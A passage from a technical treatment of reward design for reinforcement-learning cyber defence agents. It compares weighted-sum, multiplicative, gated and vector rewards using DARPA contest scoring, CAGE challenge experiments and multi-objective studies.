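In the earlier detection example, only 8.7 per cent of alarms were correct. With the bonus and no disruption penalty, a defender would isolate a host based on one such alarm, but a penalty of 5 would make it wait for more evidence.

The calculation omits several details, some of which change the threshold substantially. If an attacker on the host would try to move only half the time, the threshold with the published values rises from 31 to 49 per cent. If the move would have led to a privilege escalation and a final damaging action, isolation avoids losses of 80 instead of 10, and the threshold falls to about 10 per cent. The defender could also place a decoy, which has no immediate penalty and can earn the same bonus of 15, so isolation may not be the best choice even above the threshold. The calculation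 also leaves out the scale factor for acting outside the attacker's subnet.

Because isolation is permanent in these experiments, the recurring penalty of 0.1 per step adds about 10, before discounting, to the penalty for isolating a host at the start of a 100-step episode. That raises the threshold to 60 per cent. Once the defender reaches the cap on recurring penalties, at 15 isolated hosts or decoys, the threshold drops back to 31 per cent. The defender therefore needs weaker evidence to isolate its sixteenth host than its first, although users who have already lost 15 machines might feel the next loss more.

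### When one objective changes the value of another

A weighted sum assumes that a change in one objective has the same value whatever the levels of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call this condition additive independence in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text on decision analysis. If each objective's outcomes, taken on their own, have the same probabilities in two gambles, a person whose preferences fit a weighted sum must be indifferent between the gambles, even if they combine those outcomes differently.

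Consider a server that holds customer records. It may be online or offline, and the attacker may or may not control it. Suppose the reward subtracts 5 if the server is offline and 10 if the attacker controls it. The operator faces two gambles:

- an even chance that the server is online and clean, or offline and compromised
- an even chance that the server is online and compromised, or offline and clean.

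In both gambles the server has a 50 per cent chance of being offline and a 50 per cent chance of being compromised, so both have an expected penalty of 7.5. Most operators would prefer the first, because in its bad outcome the compromised server is offline and the attacker cannot use the connection to copy the records. The second gamble ends either with an attacker who has live access to the records or with a clean server taken offline for no benefit. Whether keeping the server online helps or harms depends on whether it is compromised, and no choice of the two weights can express that.

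A designer can fix this case by adding a term for the combination, such as an extra penalty of 20 when the server is both online and compromised. This leaves the first gamble at 7.5 and raises the second to 17.5. The reward is still a sum, but one of its terms now depends on two objectives. Doppalapudi and colleagues describe their Cyberwheel reward as "additively decomposed", yet its disruption penalty also depends on two objectives, because it applies only when the isolated host is clean. But in CAGE 2, the penalty for a restoration is 1 whether or not the machine was compromised.

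Dependence can also arise within a single objective. Suppose two login servers back each other up. If the defender takes one offline, users notice nothing, but if it takes both offline, nobody can log in. A penalty of 1 per offline server treats the two outages as equally bad. Similarly, when rewards are added over time without discounting, ten separate one-minute outages receive the same total penalty as one ten-minute outage, even if a factory could keep running through the short ones but would have to shut down for the long one.

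Keeney and Raiffa also give a more general formula for two objectives:

$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + k_{12} u_1 u_2$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ score each objective from 0 to 1, and the last term lets the importance of one objective depend on the level of the other. The formula applies when the operator's ranking of gambles on either objective stays the same at every level of the other. It becomes a weighted sum if $k_{12}$ is zero, and a product if $k_1$ and $k_2$ are zero. The operator's preferences for the customer-records server do not meet even this weaker condition, because the operator prefers to keep the server online when it is secure and to take it offline when it is compromised.

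### Multiplying the terms

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) scored its Cyber Grand Challenge by multiplying terms together. In the 2016 final, seven automated systems defended network services that contained hidden flaws, with no human help. Each system could replace a service with a patched version and attack its rivals' copies with a "proof of vulnerability", an interaction that crashes the program in a controlled way or leaks secret data. The score was not a training reward, but the developers built their systems to do well under the scoring rules, so the contest is useful evidence of how multiplied objectives affect decisions.

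The designers of the rules, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, give the score for each service in each round as

$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two measures, one for speed and resource use and one for the functionality tests the service passed. Security was 2 if no rival attacked the service successfully in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the system attacked successfully. The published score is the product of these three terms times 100, so the maximum is 400 points per service per round, as listed in Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, an online archive of the final. DARPA then added the scores across all services and 96 rounds.

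Price and colleagues multiplied the terms to signal that excelling at one part of the contest would not be enough to win. They point out that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Such a program serves no users, so its zero availability makes the whole product zero, whereas a sum would have let it keep its points for security.

When the reward is the product of security, evaluation and availability, the effect of changing one term by a given amount depends on the other two. A 0.1 drop in availability lowers the reward by 0.1 when security and evaluation are both 1, and by 0.4 when both are 2. Proportional changes trade off at a fixed rate, so halving availability always cancels a doubling of security.

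The range of each factor matters as much as the multiplication. In the final, poor availability could reduce the score to zero, while a successful attack could only halve it. The earlier qualifying event had harsher rules on security. A system scored zero for a service if its replacement stopped none of the organisers' own attacks, so submitting the original program earned nothing. The organisers did not run those attacks in the final, where a system that left its services unchanged scored 2 for each service, or 1 if a rival attacked it successfully.

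A system that replaced a service to patch it also received an availability of zero for that service for one round, which the designers intended as a stand-in for costly real-world downtime. The effect on the best strategy is easy to calculate, assuming that a service stays in the contest for ten rounds, a patch works perfectly, and any rival with a working attack uses it from the first round. The calculation ignores the system's own attacks and the delay before a patch takes effect.

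| Strategy | Total if no rival has an attack | Total if a rival has an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never patch | 20 | 10 |
| Patch at once | 18 | 18 |
| Patch after the first successful attack | 20 | 17 |

Patching immediately scores higher than waiting only if the chance of an attack exceeds two in three. In the final, competitors proved 20 of 82 services vulnerable, or about one in four. Price and colleagues conclude that patching only in response to an attack would have scored higher.

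Interviews after the event suggest that the penalty led some teams to postpone patches and to avoid replacing a service more than once, according to Price and colleagues. One team generally patched only after a sign of compromise. Another patched all but three services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them, and went back to the original program if the patch reduced availability. It sometimes abandoned a patch that worked perfectly because an unrelated service was slowing down the same machine. The team that waited for signs of compromise also left broken patches in place, but apparently because of a last-minute code change rather than as a strategy.

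Uncertainty about availability also discouraged defence. Shellphish, which finished third, complained that DARPA had not disclosed how it would convert extra running time and memory into penalties. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that the team's own measurements were too unreliable to use, so it did not test the performance of its patches during the final and relied on the organisers' feedback. The paper adds that all but two teams avoided network filters, a second form of defence, because nobody could predict how much the filters would slow a service. When factors are multiplied, a mistake about one scales down the points from all the others, so a defence with an unpredictable effect on availability is risky.

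Team Shellphish write that their system landed the most successful attacks and was exploited on the fewest services, but lost points on game strategy. It finished behind Mayhem and Xandra, which DARPA (2016) confirmed in first and second place. *Xandra* ranks its own system first for security, second for availability and only fourth for evaluation.

In a blog analysis of DARPA's data, *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) estimated that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place. The actual third-placed system scored 254,452. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 despite doing nothing for about the last 30 rounds.

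The estimate probably overstates the idle system's score. It assumes that an attack that failed against every patched rival would also have failed against an unpatched one, and fuzyll acknowledges that this may be wrong. The idle system would have lost 100 points per round for each such attack that succeeded. Losing points in only 41 of the 1,422 combinations of service and round would have dropped it below third place. Even so, an idle system would have been competitive with ones that took years to build. fuzyll blames the difficulty of the task more than the design of the contest, but the rules contributed too, since the same inaction would have scored zero under the qualifying rules.

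DARPA used a different mixture in its later AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems found and patched flaws in real software projects. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the score for each challenge as

$$\text{score} = \left[1-(1-r)^4\right] \times (V + P + S + B)$$

Here *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. The sum covers proven vulnerabilities (*V*), patches (*P*), judgements about reported flaws (*S*) and correct matches between related findings (*B*). A patch earns up to 6 points and a proven vulnerability up to 2, and both values fall by half over the time allowed. A patch earns nothing unless it fixes a flaw and passes every functionality test. This condition replaces the sliding availability factor of 2016, so a system can no longer trade some functionality for security.

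The accuracy multiplier barely penalises a first mistake. Suppose a system has two proven vulnerabilities and two patches, all accurate and worth 16 points in total. A wrong patch for another flaw would lower the multiplier from 1 to 0.9984 and reduce the score by about 0.03 points, while a correct one would add at least 3. The patch is therefore worth submitting even with a 1 per cent chance of success. If the system had already made four mistakes, a fifth would reduce the score by about 0.5 points. By this calculation, some teams were more cautious than they needed to be. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), written by a competitor, describes three teams' patching strategies as conservative and attributes the differences between teams to their tolerance for risk and their understanding of the scoring.

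### Putting a goal ahead of a metric

The 2025 rule for patches is a gate, a condition an outcome must meet to qualify for a higher range of scores. *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues, 2025) builds a gate into the reward of a learning defender. The researchers, from the non-profit MITRE and the US National Security Agency, wanted one agent to learn many defensive tasks. Writing a separate reward by hand for each task was impractical, so they gave each task a goal, which the agent either meets or misses, and a metric, which it should keep low.

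In their most demanding task, the goal is that the attacker compromises no real asset and declares victory after being fooled by a fake one. The metric *x* adds the share of steps in which the defender intervenes to a penalty for failures that users experience. At the end of the episode, the defender receives

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x^2} + 0.5 & \text{if it met the goal} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x^2} & \text{if it missed the goal} \end{cases}$$

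The exponential term is 1 when *x* is zero and falls towards zero as *x* grows. An episode that misses the goal therefore scores at most 0.5, and an episode that meets it scores more than 0.5, however disruptive it is.

Not every reward scores all wins above all losses. Molina-Markham and colleagues also describe one that adds 1 for a win and subtracts 1 for a loss, adds between −1 and 1 for quality of service, and subtracts up to 1 each for isolating hosts and for relocating protected ones. Before rescaling, a win with the worst service and the largest penalties scores −2, while a loss with perfect service and no interventions scores 0.

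The gate makes the score depend heavily on how the goal is defined. In the most demanding task, a defender that stops the attacker by isolating a host, without fooling them, misses the goal and can score no more than 0.5. The same limit applies to a defender that lets the attacker compromise a real asset, yet an operator would probably consider stopping the attacker a success.

The metric's curve also determines how much an increase in disruption counts against the other terms, and this varies with the level of disruption. Raising *x* from 0 to 0.1 lowers this part of the reward by only 0.005, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers it by 0.043, more than eight times as much. Beyond about 3, further increases make almost no difference. The researchers expressed their metrics as ratios and warn that larger numbers would push this part of the reward to zero too quickly.

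The priority given to the goal holds when comparing two known outcomes, but training compares averages over many uncertain ones. The average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 0.5 \times P(\text{goal met}) + 0.5 \times \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-x^2}\right]$$

which is a weighted sum. A higher chance of meeting the goal adds to the reward, and so does lower disruption, so the defender can trade one for the other.

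Suppose one defender always meets the goal but disrupts the network heavily (*x* = 1.5), scoring 0.55 in every episode. A second barely disrupts the network (*x* = 0.1) but meets the goal in only 60 per cent of episodes. Its average is 0.80, so training would favour it. Even if it met the goal in only 20 per cent of episodes, it would average 0.60 and still score higher than the first. If missing the goal means losing a critical server, the operator may well prefer the defender that always succeeds.

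The average reward may also not show how often the defender succeeds. When Molina-Markham and colleagues trained an agent on their goals in rough order of difficulty, it reached an average reward of 0.75. A defender could get that average by always meeting the goal with moderate disruption, or by meeting it half the time with no disruption. They also report that the attacker compromised a real asset in 10 per cent of cases.

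A larger bonus for meeting the goal would limit how much security the defender trades for lower disruption, but would not stop the trade entirely. Lower disruption can add at most 0.5 to the average reward. If the bonus were 50 instead of 0.5, that gain could offset no more than a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of meeting the goal. But the disruption metric would then account for at most about 1 per cent of the reward for a successful episode, and the defender might learn little about avoiding disruption. An operator who would accept no loss of security in return for better service needs a constraint or a strict priority ordering, because with any finite bonus the defender would still accept some fall in the chance of meeting the goal in return for less disruption.

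## Choosing and changing the weights

In cyber defence, the size of that bonus, like every other weight, usually comes from the designer's judgement. Domain experts typically write the reward, according to Hicks and colleagues, who give an illustrative example with −2 for a compromised host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for making no intervention. They advise designers to justify such values by operational requirements and to document the reasons.

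A designer can test these values by working out the trade-offs they imply and asking the operator whether they are acceptable. In the example, twenty steps without an intervention earn as much as one compromise loses, and an operator can object to that without understanding reinforcement learning. The designer can also train defenders with several values of the same weight. If halving the weight doesn't change their behaviour, its exact size hardly matters. Either test can expose a bad weight without showing what its value should be.

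### Estimating costs in money

Expressing every term in money gives them all the same unit, and an operator can check at least some of the estimates against records. For example, if reimaging a workstation takes an hour of a technician's time at $60 and keeps an employee from working for two hours at $40 an hour, it costs $140. The cost of leaving an intruder in place is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what the intruder would have done next. Serious breaches are also rare, so an organisation's own records may contain none.

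Uncertainty about the cost of leaving an intruder alone does not always affect the decision. If that cost is $1,400, the reimaging threshold from the earlier example is 10 per cent. At $14,000 it is 1 per cent, and at $140,000 it is 0.1 per cent. In the earlier detection example, 8.7 per cent of alarms were correct, so reimaging after an alarm is worthwhile if an undisturbed intruder costs more than about $1,600. An operator who is unsure whether the cost is $5,000 or $500,000 can still decide to reimage.

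A trained defender makes many decisions, each with its own break-even point, so the designer would have to repeat the check for each important decision. An operator may also be unable to put a credible price on some harms, such as an outage at a hospital or a military base, and may find it easier to compare outcomes directly.

### Ranges and swing weighting

A ratio of importance between two reward terms has meaning only once each term has a range, from a stated worst outcome to a stated best one. An operator might say that security matters twice as much as availability, but this does not determine the weights, because it does not specify how much of each is being compared. Preventing one minute of compromise on a spare laptop matters less than preventing a week-long outage, even to an operator who values security more in general.

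Swing weighting, a standard method in decision analysis, builds the ranges into the question. The steps are:

1. Choose a unit for each term, and fix its worst and best plausible outcomes over some period.
2. Imagine that every term is at its worst. Ask the operator which one they would most want to move to its best, and give that change, or "swing", 100 points.
3. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth compared with the first.
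4. Divide the points for each swing by the size of its range to get a penalty per unit.
5. Test the penalties on trades that the operator has not yet considered, and revise the points if the operator rejects the results.

The next table applies the first four steps to a month on an invented office network.

| Term | Worst outcome | Best outcome | Points for the swing | Penalty per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
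| Compromise | 400 host-hours | 0 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Lost service | 100 user-hours | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Reimaging | 20 machines | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

This operator values the security swing twice as highly as the availability swing. Yet an hour of lost service for one user carries twice the penalty of an hour of compromise on one host, because the range for compromise is four times as wide. For the fifth step, the designer could ask whether the operator would accept two host-hours of compromise to prevent an hour's outage for one user.

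Now suppose the operator realises that lost service could reach 400 user-hours in a bad month. If they still say that security matters twice as much as availability, the penalty for a user-hour falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If they care about each user-hour as much as before, they should instead raise the availability swing to 200 points, twice the security swing. The same preferences can therefore be described as putting either objective first, depending on the range.

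The fourth step assumes that every unit within a range is equally bad. The designer can check this by asking whether reducing lost service from 100 user-hours to 50 is worth as much as reducing it from 50 to zero. The method also has the same limits as any weighted sum, so it cannot represent the operator's preferences about the customer-records server.

### How rescaling changes a weight

Changing the scale of a reward term changes its effective weight, even if its coefficient stays the same. Suppose a reward subtracts the share of hosts that are compromised and also subtracts 0.2 for each restoration. On a 10-host network, a compromised host lowers the reward by 0.1 per step, so restoring it is worthwhile if this prevents more than two steps of compromise. On a 100-host network, the same host lowers the reward by 0.01 per step, so the restoration has to prevent more than 20 steps of compromise.

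Automatic scaling can have the same effect during training. If the software divides each term by its largest value so far, one unusual episode that raises the maximum lost service from 100 to 400 user-hours cuts the penalty for every later user-hour by three-quarters. Designers can avoid this by fixing the ranges before training and recording each weight as a penalty per physical unit, such as a host-hour.

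Multiplying every term by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still change which policy a learning algorithm finds.

### The 2023 study of penalty sizes

In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) tested this in CAGE 2. They took the defender that had won the challenge, which combined PPO with a fixed rule for choosing decoys, retrained it on a corrected version of the simulator, and then changed the rewards it learnt from. For each setting and each attacker, they trained 15 defenders from scratch for 75,000 episodes and tested them for 1,000 episodes at each of three episode lengths. They scored all the defenders with the original CAGE 2 reward, so the scores are comparable.

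Three settings changed the penalties, which were originally 0.1, 1 and 10. One divided them all by ten, another multiplied them all by ten, and a third multiplied only the two larger penalties by ten. Two more added a bonus of 0.1 or 1 to every step that would otherwise have had zero reward.

The last setting added a curiosity bonus, which the defender earns when a neural network wrongly predicts what the defender will observe next. This encourages the defender to try unfamiliar actions. The table gives the average scores over 100 steps, and scores closer to zero are better.

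| Training reward | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties (0.1, 1, 10) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by ten (0.01, 0.1, 1) | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by ten (1, 10, 100) | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Larger two multiplied by ten (0.1, 10, 100) | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Original, with a bonus of 0.1 | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Original, with a bonus of 1 | −15.8 | −17.2 |
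| Original, with curiosity | −18.1 | −19.0 |

Against B-line, the size of the penalties made no significant difference to the final score, but it did affect the speed of learning. Defenders trained with either of the two larger penalty settings did better over the first 10,000 episodes, and those with the smallest penalties took much longer to catch up.

Against Meander, the defenders trained on the smallest penalties lost more than two and a half times as many points as the baseline, even though both had the same exchange rates. Bates and colleagues suggest that very small, infrequent penalties gave the defender too weak a signal. They kept the learning rate and other training settings fixed, so different settings might have closed the gap.

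The defenders with the smallest penalties may have learned to protect the servers but not the ordinary hosts, which carried the lowest penalty. These defenders lost 26.7 points more in 100-step episodes than in 50-step ones, or about 0.5 per extra step, which equals the penalty for five ordinary hosts under the attacker's control. Total scores cannot confirm this explanation.

The bonuses also change the effective relative weights of the penalties. With a bonus of 1 for each step without penalties, a single compromised user host lowers the reward by 1.1 per step instead of 0.1, because the defender also loses the bonus. A restoration on an otherwise clean network lowers it by 2 instead of 1, so the ratio between the two falls from ten to less than two. A second compromised host lowers the reward by only another 0.1, because the defender has already lost the bonus. The defenders apparently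 did not exploit the bonus by avoiding the discovery of intruders, and neither bonus significantly improved the 100-step scores.

Curiosity made the scores worse and more variable. A bonus 100 times as large did not help either in a small test with one model. Foley and colleagues had earlier found that curiosity improved a CAGE 2 defender against B-line. Bates and colleagues suggest that bug fixes in the simulator and the fixed decoy rule may have removed the need for more exploration.

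The 2023 paper concluded that changing the reward could speed up learning and improve performance, but could also do harm. In their 2026 study, Bates and colleagues call those results inconclusive, noting that the earlier work judged defenders only by total reward and did not consider the learning algorithm, the order of play, worst-case risk, the reliability of training or larger networks. The Meander results still show that equal exchange rates do not guarantee equally good defenders, but they come from one algorithm on one small network.

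### Learning weights from experts' choices

Experts who struggle to state a weight may still be able to say which of two incidents went better. Suppose an analyst prefers an incident with 10 user-hours of lost service to one with 30 host-hours of compromise. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two, the penalty for a user-hour must be less than three times the penalty for a host-hour. If the analyst also prefers 15 host-hours to 10 user-hours, it must be more than 1.5 times. The ratio of two in the swing-weighting example satisfies both conditions.

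Experts are not perfectly consistent, so preference-learning methods usually treat each choice as a matter of probability. A common model is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards of the two incidents under the weights being tested. When the totals are equal, the model predicts an even split. A lead of 2 for incident *A* raises the chance that the expert prefers it to about 88 per cent. The software searches for weights that make the experts' actual choices as likely as possible. The designer can then test the weights on comparisons held back from the fitting.

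Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses records of experts' actions to find a reward under which those actions would have been good choices. It needs no extra interviews, but many different rewards can fit the same actions, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. The records may also reflect something other than the experts' priorities. If a company's procedures require analysts to isolate every suspicious server, the inferred reward may put little weight on lost service.

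Both methods can learn only about trade-offs that appear in the data. If no comparison involves the operational server, its weight remains a guess. Hicks and colleagues' advice on designing rewards covers how to justify, align and simplify them, but includes neither method.

### Rewards written by a language model

A designer can also ask a language model to turn a verbal description into numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the Cyberwheel simulator and a file of baseline values set by experts. They told it to answer as an expert in cyber operations and asked how to make the defender more proactive. They then refined the request so that placing a decoy would still carry some penalty. The next table gives the three sets of values for the defender's actions, with the immediate reward listed before the recurring one.

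| Action | Experts' baseline | First proactive version | Second proactive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0, 0 | −5, −1 | −5, −1 |
| Place a decoy | −20, 0 | +20, +2 | −5, −0.5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1, 0 | −10, −2 | −10, 0 |

The second version was meant to represent a proactive defender with limited resources. It penalises decoys, but doing nothing has the same immediate penalty and a larger recurring one. On these values alone, the defender never reduces its penalty by doing nothing instead of deploying a decoy. Checking each penalty separately would miss this, because the defender's choice depends on how the penalties for its available actions compare.

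The researchers also used the model to create aggressive and stealthy attacker "personas". For the aggressive persona, the model raised the immediate penalty for the attacker's final damaging action from 50 to 150. For the stealthy one, it reduced that penalty to 15. It also gave every attacker action a recurring penalty, which the baseline did not have.

The recurring penalties can easily outweigh the immediate ones. In the paper's formula, the reward at each step includes all recurring values accumulated so far. For the stealthy persona, a ping sweep has an immediate penalty of 0.5 and a recurring penalty of 3. A sweep in the first of 100 steps would therefore reduce the total reward by about 300 points before discounting, while the final damaging action in the last step would reduce it by 65. A designer who compared only the immediate penalties would think the damaging action was 30 times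 as serious as the sweep.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender for each combination of the three defender rewards and three attacker personas. They tested each combination in 50 episodes and recorded how long the attacker took to cause its first damage. The next table gives the number of steps the defender held out for in 95 per cent of episodes, so higher is better.

| Defender | Baseline attacker | Stealthy attacker | Aggressive attacker |
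|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| First proactive version | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Second proactive version | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The time to first damage does not depend on the reward values, so the test was independent of the reward in that respect. The attacker followed the same script in every case, and the researchers confirmed that it chose its actions with similar frequency throughout. The personas changed only how heavily the reward penalised those actions. The columns therefore compare defenders trained with different penalties, all facing the same attacker rather than three kinds of attacker.

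This undermines the paper's main recommendation to use the baseline defender against a baseline attacker and switch to the second proactive version against a stealthy or aggressive one. In these experiments, a defender could not tell the attackers apart by their behaviour. A simpler reading is that the second proactive reward, combined with the stealthy penalties, produced the defender that held out longest.

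Even that result is tentative. Five per cent of 50 episodes is two or three episodes, so a few unusual ones could change the ranking. The measure ignores the cost of decoys and any damage after the first. The study also did not compare the language model with a person given the same request, and anyone who reduced the experts' baseline penalty of 20 for each decoy might have produced a similar improvement. The method includes an optional step in which experts refine the model's values, and the researchers propose letting the model revise them itself using the results of training.

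### Weights that change with the mission

An operator's priorities can change during an operation, and the reward can change with them. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military base that moves through three phases in each 500-step episode. In Phase 1, all zones have the same low priority. During Mission A, the operational and restricted zones of one deployed network have high priority, and during Mission B those of a second deployed network do.

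The next table gives the published penalties. The three numbers in each entry are for a user's local work failing, a user failing to access a service, and attacker impact or access. All penalties for the internet zone are zero.

| Zone | Phase 1 | Mission A | Mission B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Contractor network | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
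| Operational Zone A | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 10 |

When Mission A begins, the penalties for failed work and attacker impact in Operational Zone A both increase tenfold. The penalty for failing to access a service falls to zero because the mission plan disconnects that zone from all the others. Within the zone, a failed task still carries the same penalty as an attacker impact, so the balance between disruption and security stays the same. The new weights change how much the zone matters relative to the rest of the network, and how much events there matter during the mission compared with before it.

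The best time to remove an intruder is just before the priority rises. Restoring a host takes five steps, and the user's work fails while the host is unavailable. If the user tries to work at every step, restoring a host in Operational Zone A loses the defender up to 5 points for failed work before the mission and up to 50 during it. A defender can only learn this timing if it can tell which phase it is in. In CAGE 4, the defenders' observations include the policy for connections between zones, which is different in each phase.

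Weights that change with the mission also give designers more values to justify and more chances to make a mistake. The documentation does not explain why Restricted Zone B has penalties of 1, 1 and 1 during Mission A, while Restricted Zone A, its counterpart in Mission B, has penalties of 1, 3 and 3. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) reprints the tables with a penalty of 3 instead of 1 when a user in Restricted Zone B cannot access a service during Mission B.

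Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that the simulator also subtracts one point for every restoration a blue agent requests, a penalty that does not appear in the official tables. This penalty is the same in every phase. It equals the Phase 1 penalty for one failed task in an operational zone, and is a tenth of the penalty for one failed task in a zone that is carrying out a mission.

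The unlisted restoration penalty accounts for much of the published scores. Rice and colleagues examined KEEP and H-MARL Expert, two trained defenders that other researchers use for comparison. The penalty made up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's total loss and 27.3 per cent of H-MARL Expert's, and it accounted for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between them. The simulator also penalises restorations requested while the agent is still carrying out an earlier action, even though it ignores those requests. KEEP normally checks that it is free before making a request. When the researchers switched off that check, its score fell by 99.6 points per episode, almost entirely because of penalties for restorations that never happened.

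CAGE 4 fixes the weights for all three phases before training begins. If an operator's priorities change in a way the phases do not cover, the designer has to set new weights and retrain the defender, unless the training method kept the objectives separate.

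## Keeping the objectives separate

### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

To keep the objectives separate, a training method records one score for each of them at every step instead of adding the scores together. The reward becomes a vector, or list of numbers:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = (r_{1,t},\ r_{2,t},\ \dots,\ r_{n,t})$$

With two objectives, the reward is a vector of two numbers, such as one score for security and one for users' access to services. The return is then also a vector, with one total for each objective.

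Some comparisons between vectors need no weights. If higher numbers are better, a policy with a return of (8, 5) dominates one with (6, 5), meaning that it does better on security and no worse on access. Neither (8, 5) nor (5, 8) dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on what the operator prefers. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. An operator can discard the rest and choose from the front after seeing what each trade-off involves.

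### What a weighted sum cannot select

Searching for the Pareto front by training one policy for each of many sets of weights can miss part of it. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for security and access. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If security has a weight of *w* and access has a weight of 1 − *w*, their weighted sums are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. At least one of the two extreme policies always scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects (4, 4), although it is the only policy that provides some of both. This happens because (4, 4) lies below the straight line joining the two extremes. A policy at (6, 6), which is above that line, would have the highest sum for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

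Chebyshev scoring can select such a policy. The designer names an ideal result, measures how far each policy falls short of it on each objective, and judges the policy by its largest weighted shortfall:

$$d = \max_i\ w_i\,(z_i - f_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the ideal score on objective *i*, $f_i$ is the policy's actual score, and the best policy is the one with the smallest *d*. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights of 1, each extreme policy has a distance of 10 and (4, 4) has a distance of 6, so (4, 4) is best. Only the worst shortfall counts, so excellent security cannot make up for a complete loss of access.

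An operator could also toss a coin before each episode to choose between the two extreme policies. Over many episodes this averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, but each episode leaves the network with either no security or no user access. The coin toss suits an operator who cares about long-run averages, but one who needs every incident to go tolerably well would do better with (4, 4).

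### Security against user access in CAGE 2

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to CAGE 2. It first split the original reward into two objectives, one for the attacker's access to machines and the other for the defender's restorations and attacks on the operational server. The defender reached almost the best possible score on the second objective every time, so there was little trade-off to study. To make the task harder, the paper increased the user machines from five to nine and the enterprise servers from three to six, and lengthened the episodes to 512 steps. The attacker was Meander.

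The main experiment kept the whole CAGE 2 reward as the security objective and added a second objective for user access. At each step, a simulated user tries to connect to a randomly selected machine, and the defender earns a point for each port the user can reach. The defender can open ports by starting services and closes them when it restores a machine. In CAGE 2, the services a defender can start are decoys, so the score probably includes fake services that no real user needs.

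The study compared two learning methods. Multi-objective PPO estimates each action's advantage (how much better it turned out than expected) separately for each objective. It then combines the estimates using weights fixed before training, so each set of weights needs its own training run. A Pareto-conditioned network receives a target return for each objective along with its observation of the computer network, so the operator can train it once and then choose different targets.

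Using separate advantages helped even when the operator's preferences stayed the same. With the original CAGE 2 reward split into two equally weighted parts, multi-objective PPO learnt about 30 per cent faster than ordinary PPO and reached a final reward about 17 per cent higher, over ten training runs each. Equal weights leave the exchange rates unchanged, so the improvement presumably comes from how the algorithm learns. O'Driscoll and colleagues suggest that one part may have been much easier to learn than the other.

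To study the trade-off between security and access, they trained 11 policies, raising the weight on access from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The paper's appendix lists 11 pairs of average returns, apparently in order of weight. The table shows eight of these pairs.

| Weight on user access | Security return | User-access return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.2 | −716 | 2,699 |
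| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 |
| 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.6 roughly doubled user access. The researchers describe the effect on security as minimal, but the security loss grew by 69 per cent. Even so, the defender gained about five points of access for each point of security it gave up. Between 0.6 and 1, it gained only 0.2 points. In an example episode at the highest weight, the attacker disrupted the operational server. An operator could see these trade-offs in the table, but not in a single weighted total.

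The table also shows that training did not always find the best policy for a given set of weights. The policy trained with a weight of 0.4 did worse on both objectives than the one trained with 0.3, so it is not on the Pareto front. Applying a weight of 0.4 to the totals in the table gives the policy trained with 0.6 a score of 1,231, compared with 819 for the policy trained with 0.4. The comparison is inexact because training discounted later rewards and rescaled the advantages, but the gap is large.

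Replacing the weighted sum with Chebyshev scoring produced some slightly better policies, but more of the policies clustered at the extremes. Switching between the two most extreme policies halfway through an episode changed the defender's behaviour as intended. An operator could therefore prepare several policies and switch between them during an incident.

The Pareto-conditioned network was much less successful. The researchers gave it the average returns of the 11 PPO policies as targets, but it tended to produce similar results whichever target it received. It often gave users more access than the PPO policies did, but its security was generally worse, and results varied greatly between episodes. O'Driscoll and colleagues explain that the method cannot distinguish good actions from good luck. If an attacker happens to wander through unimportant machines, the network learns to associate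 whatever the defender did with a high return. Luck had considerable influence in this experiment because both the attacker and the simulated users behaved randomly.

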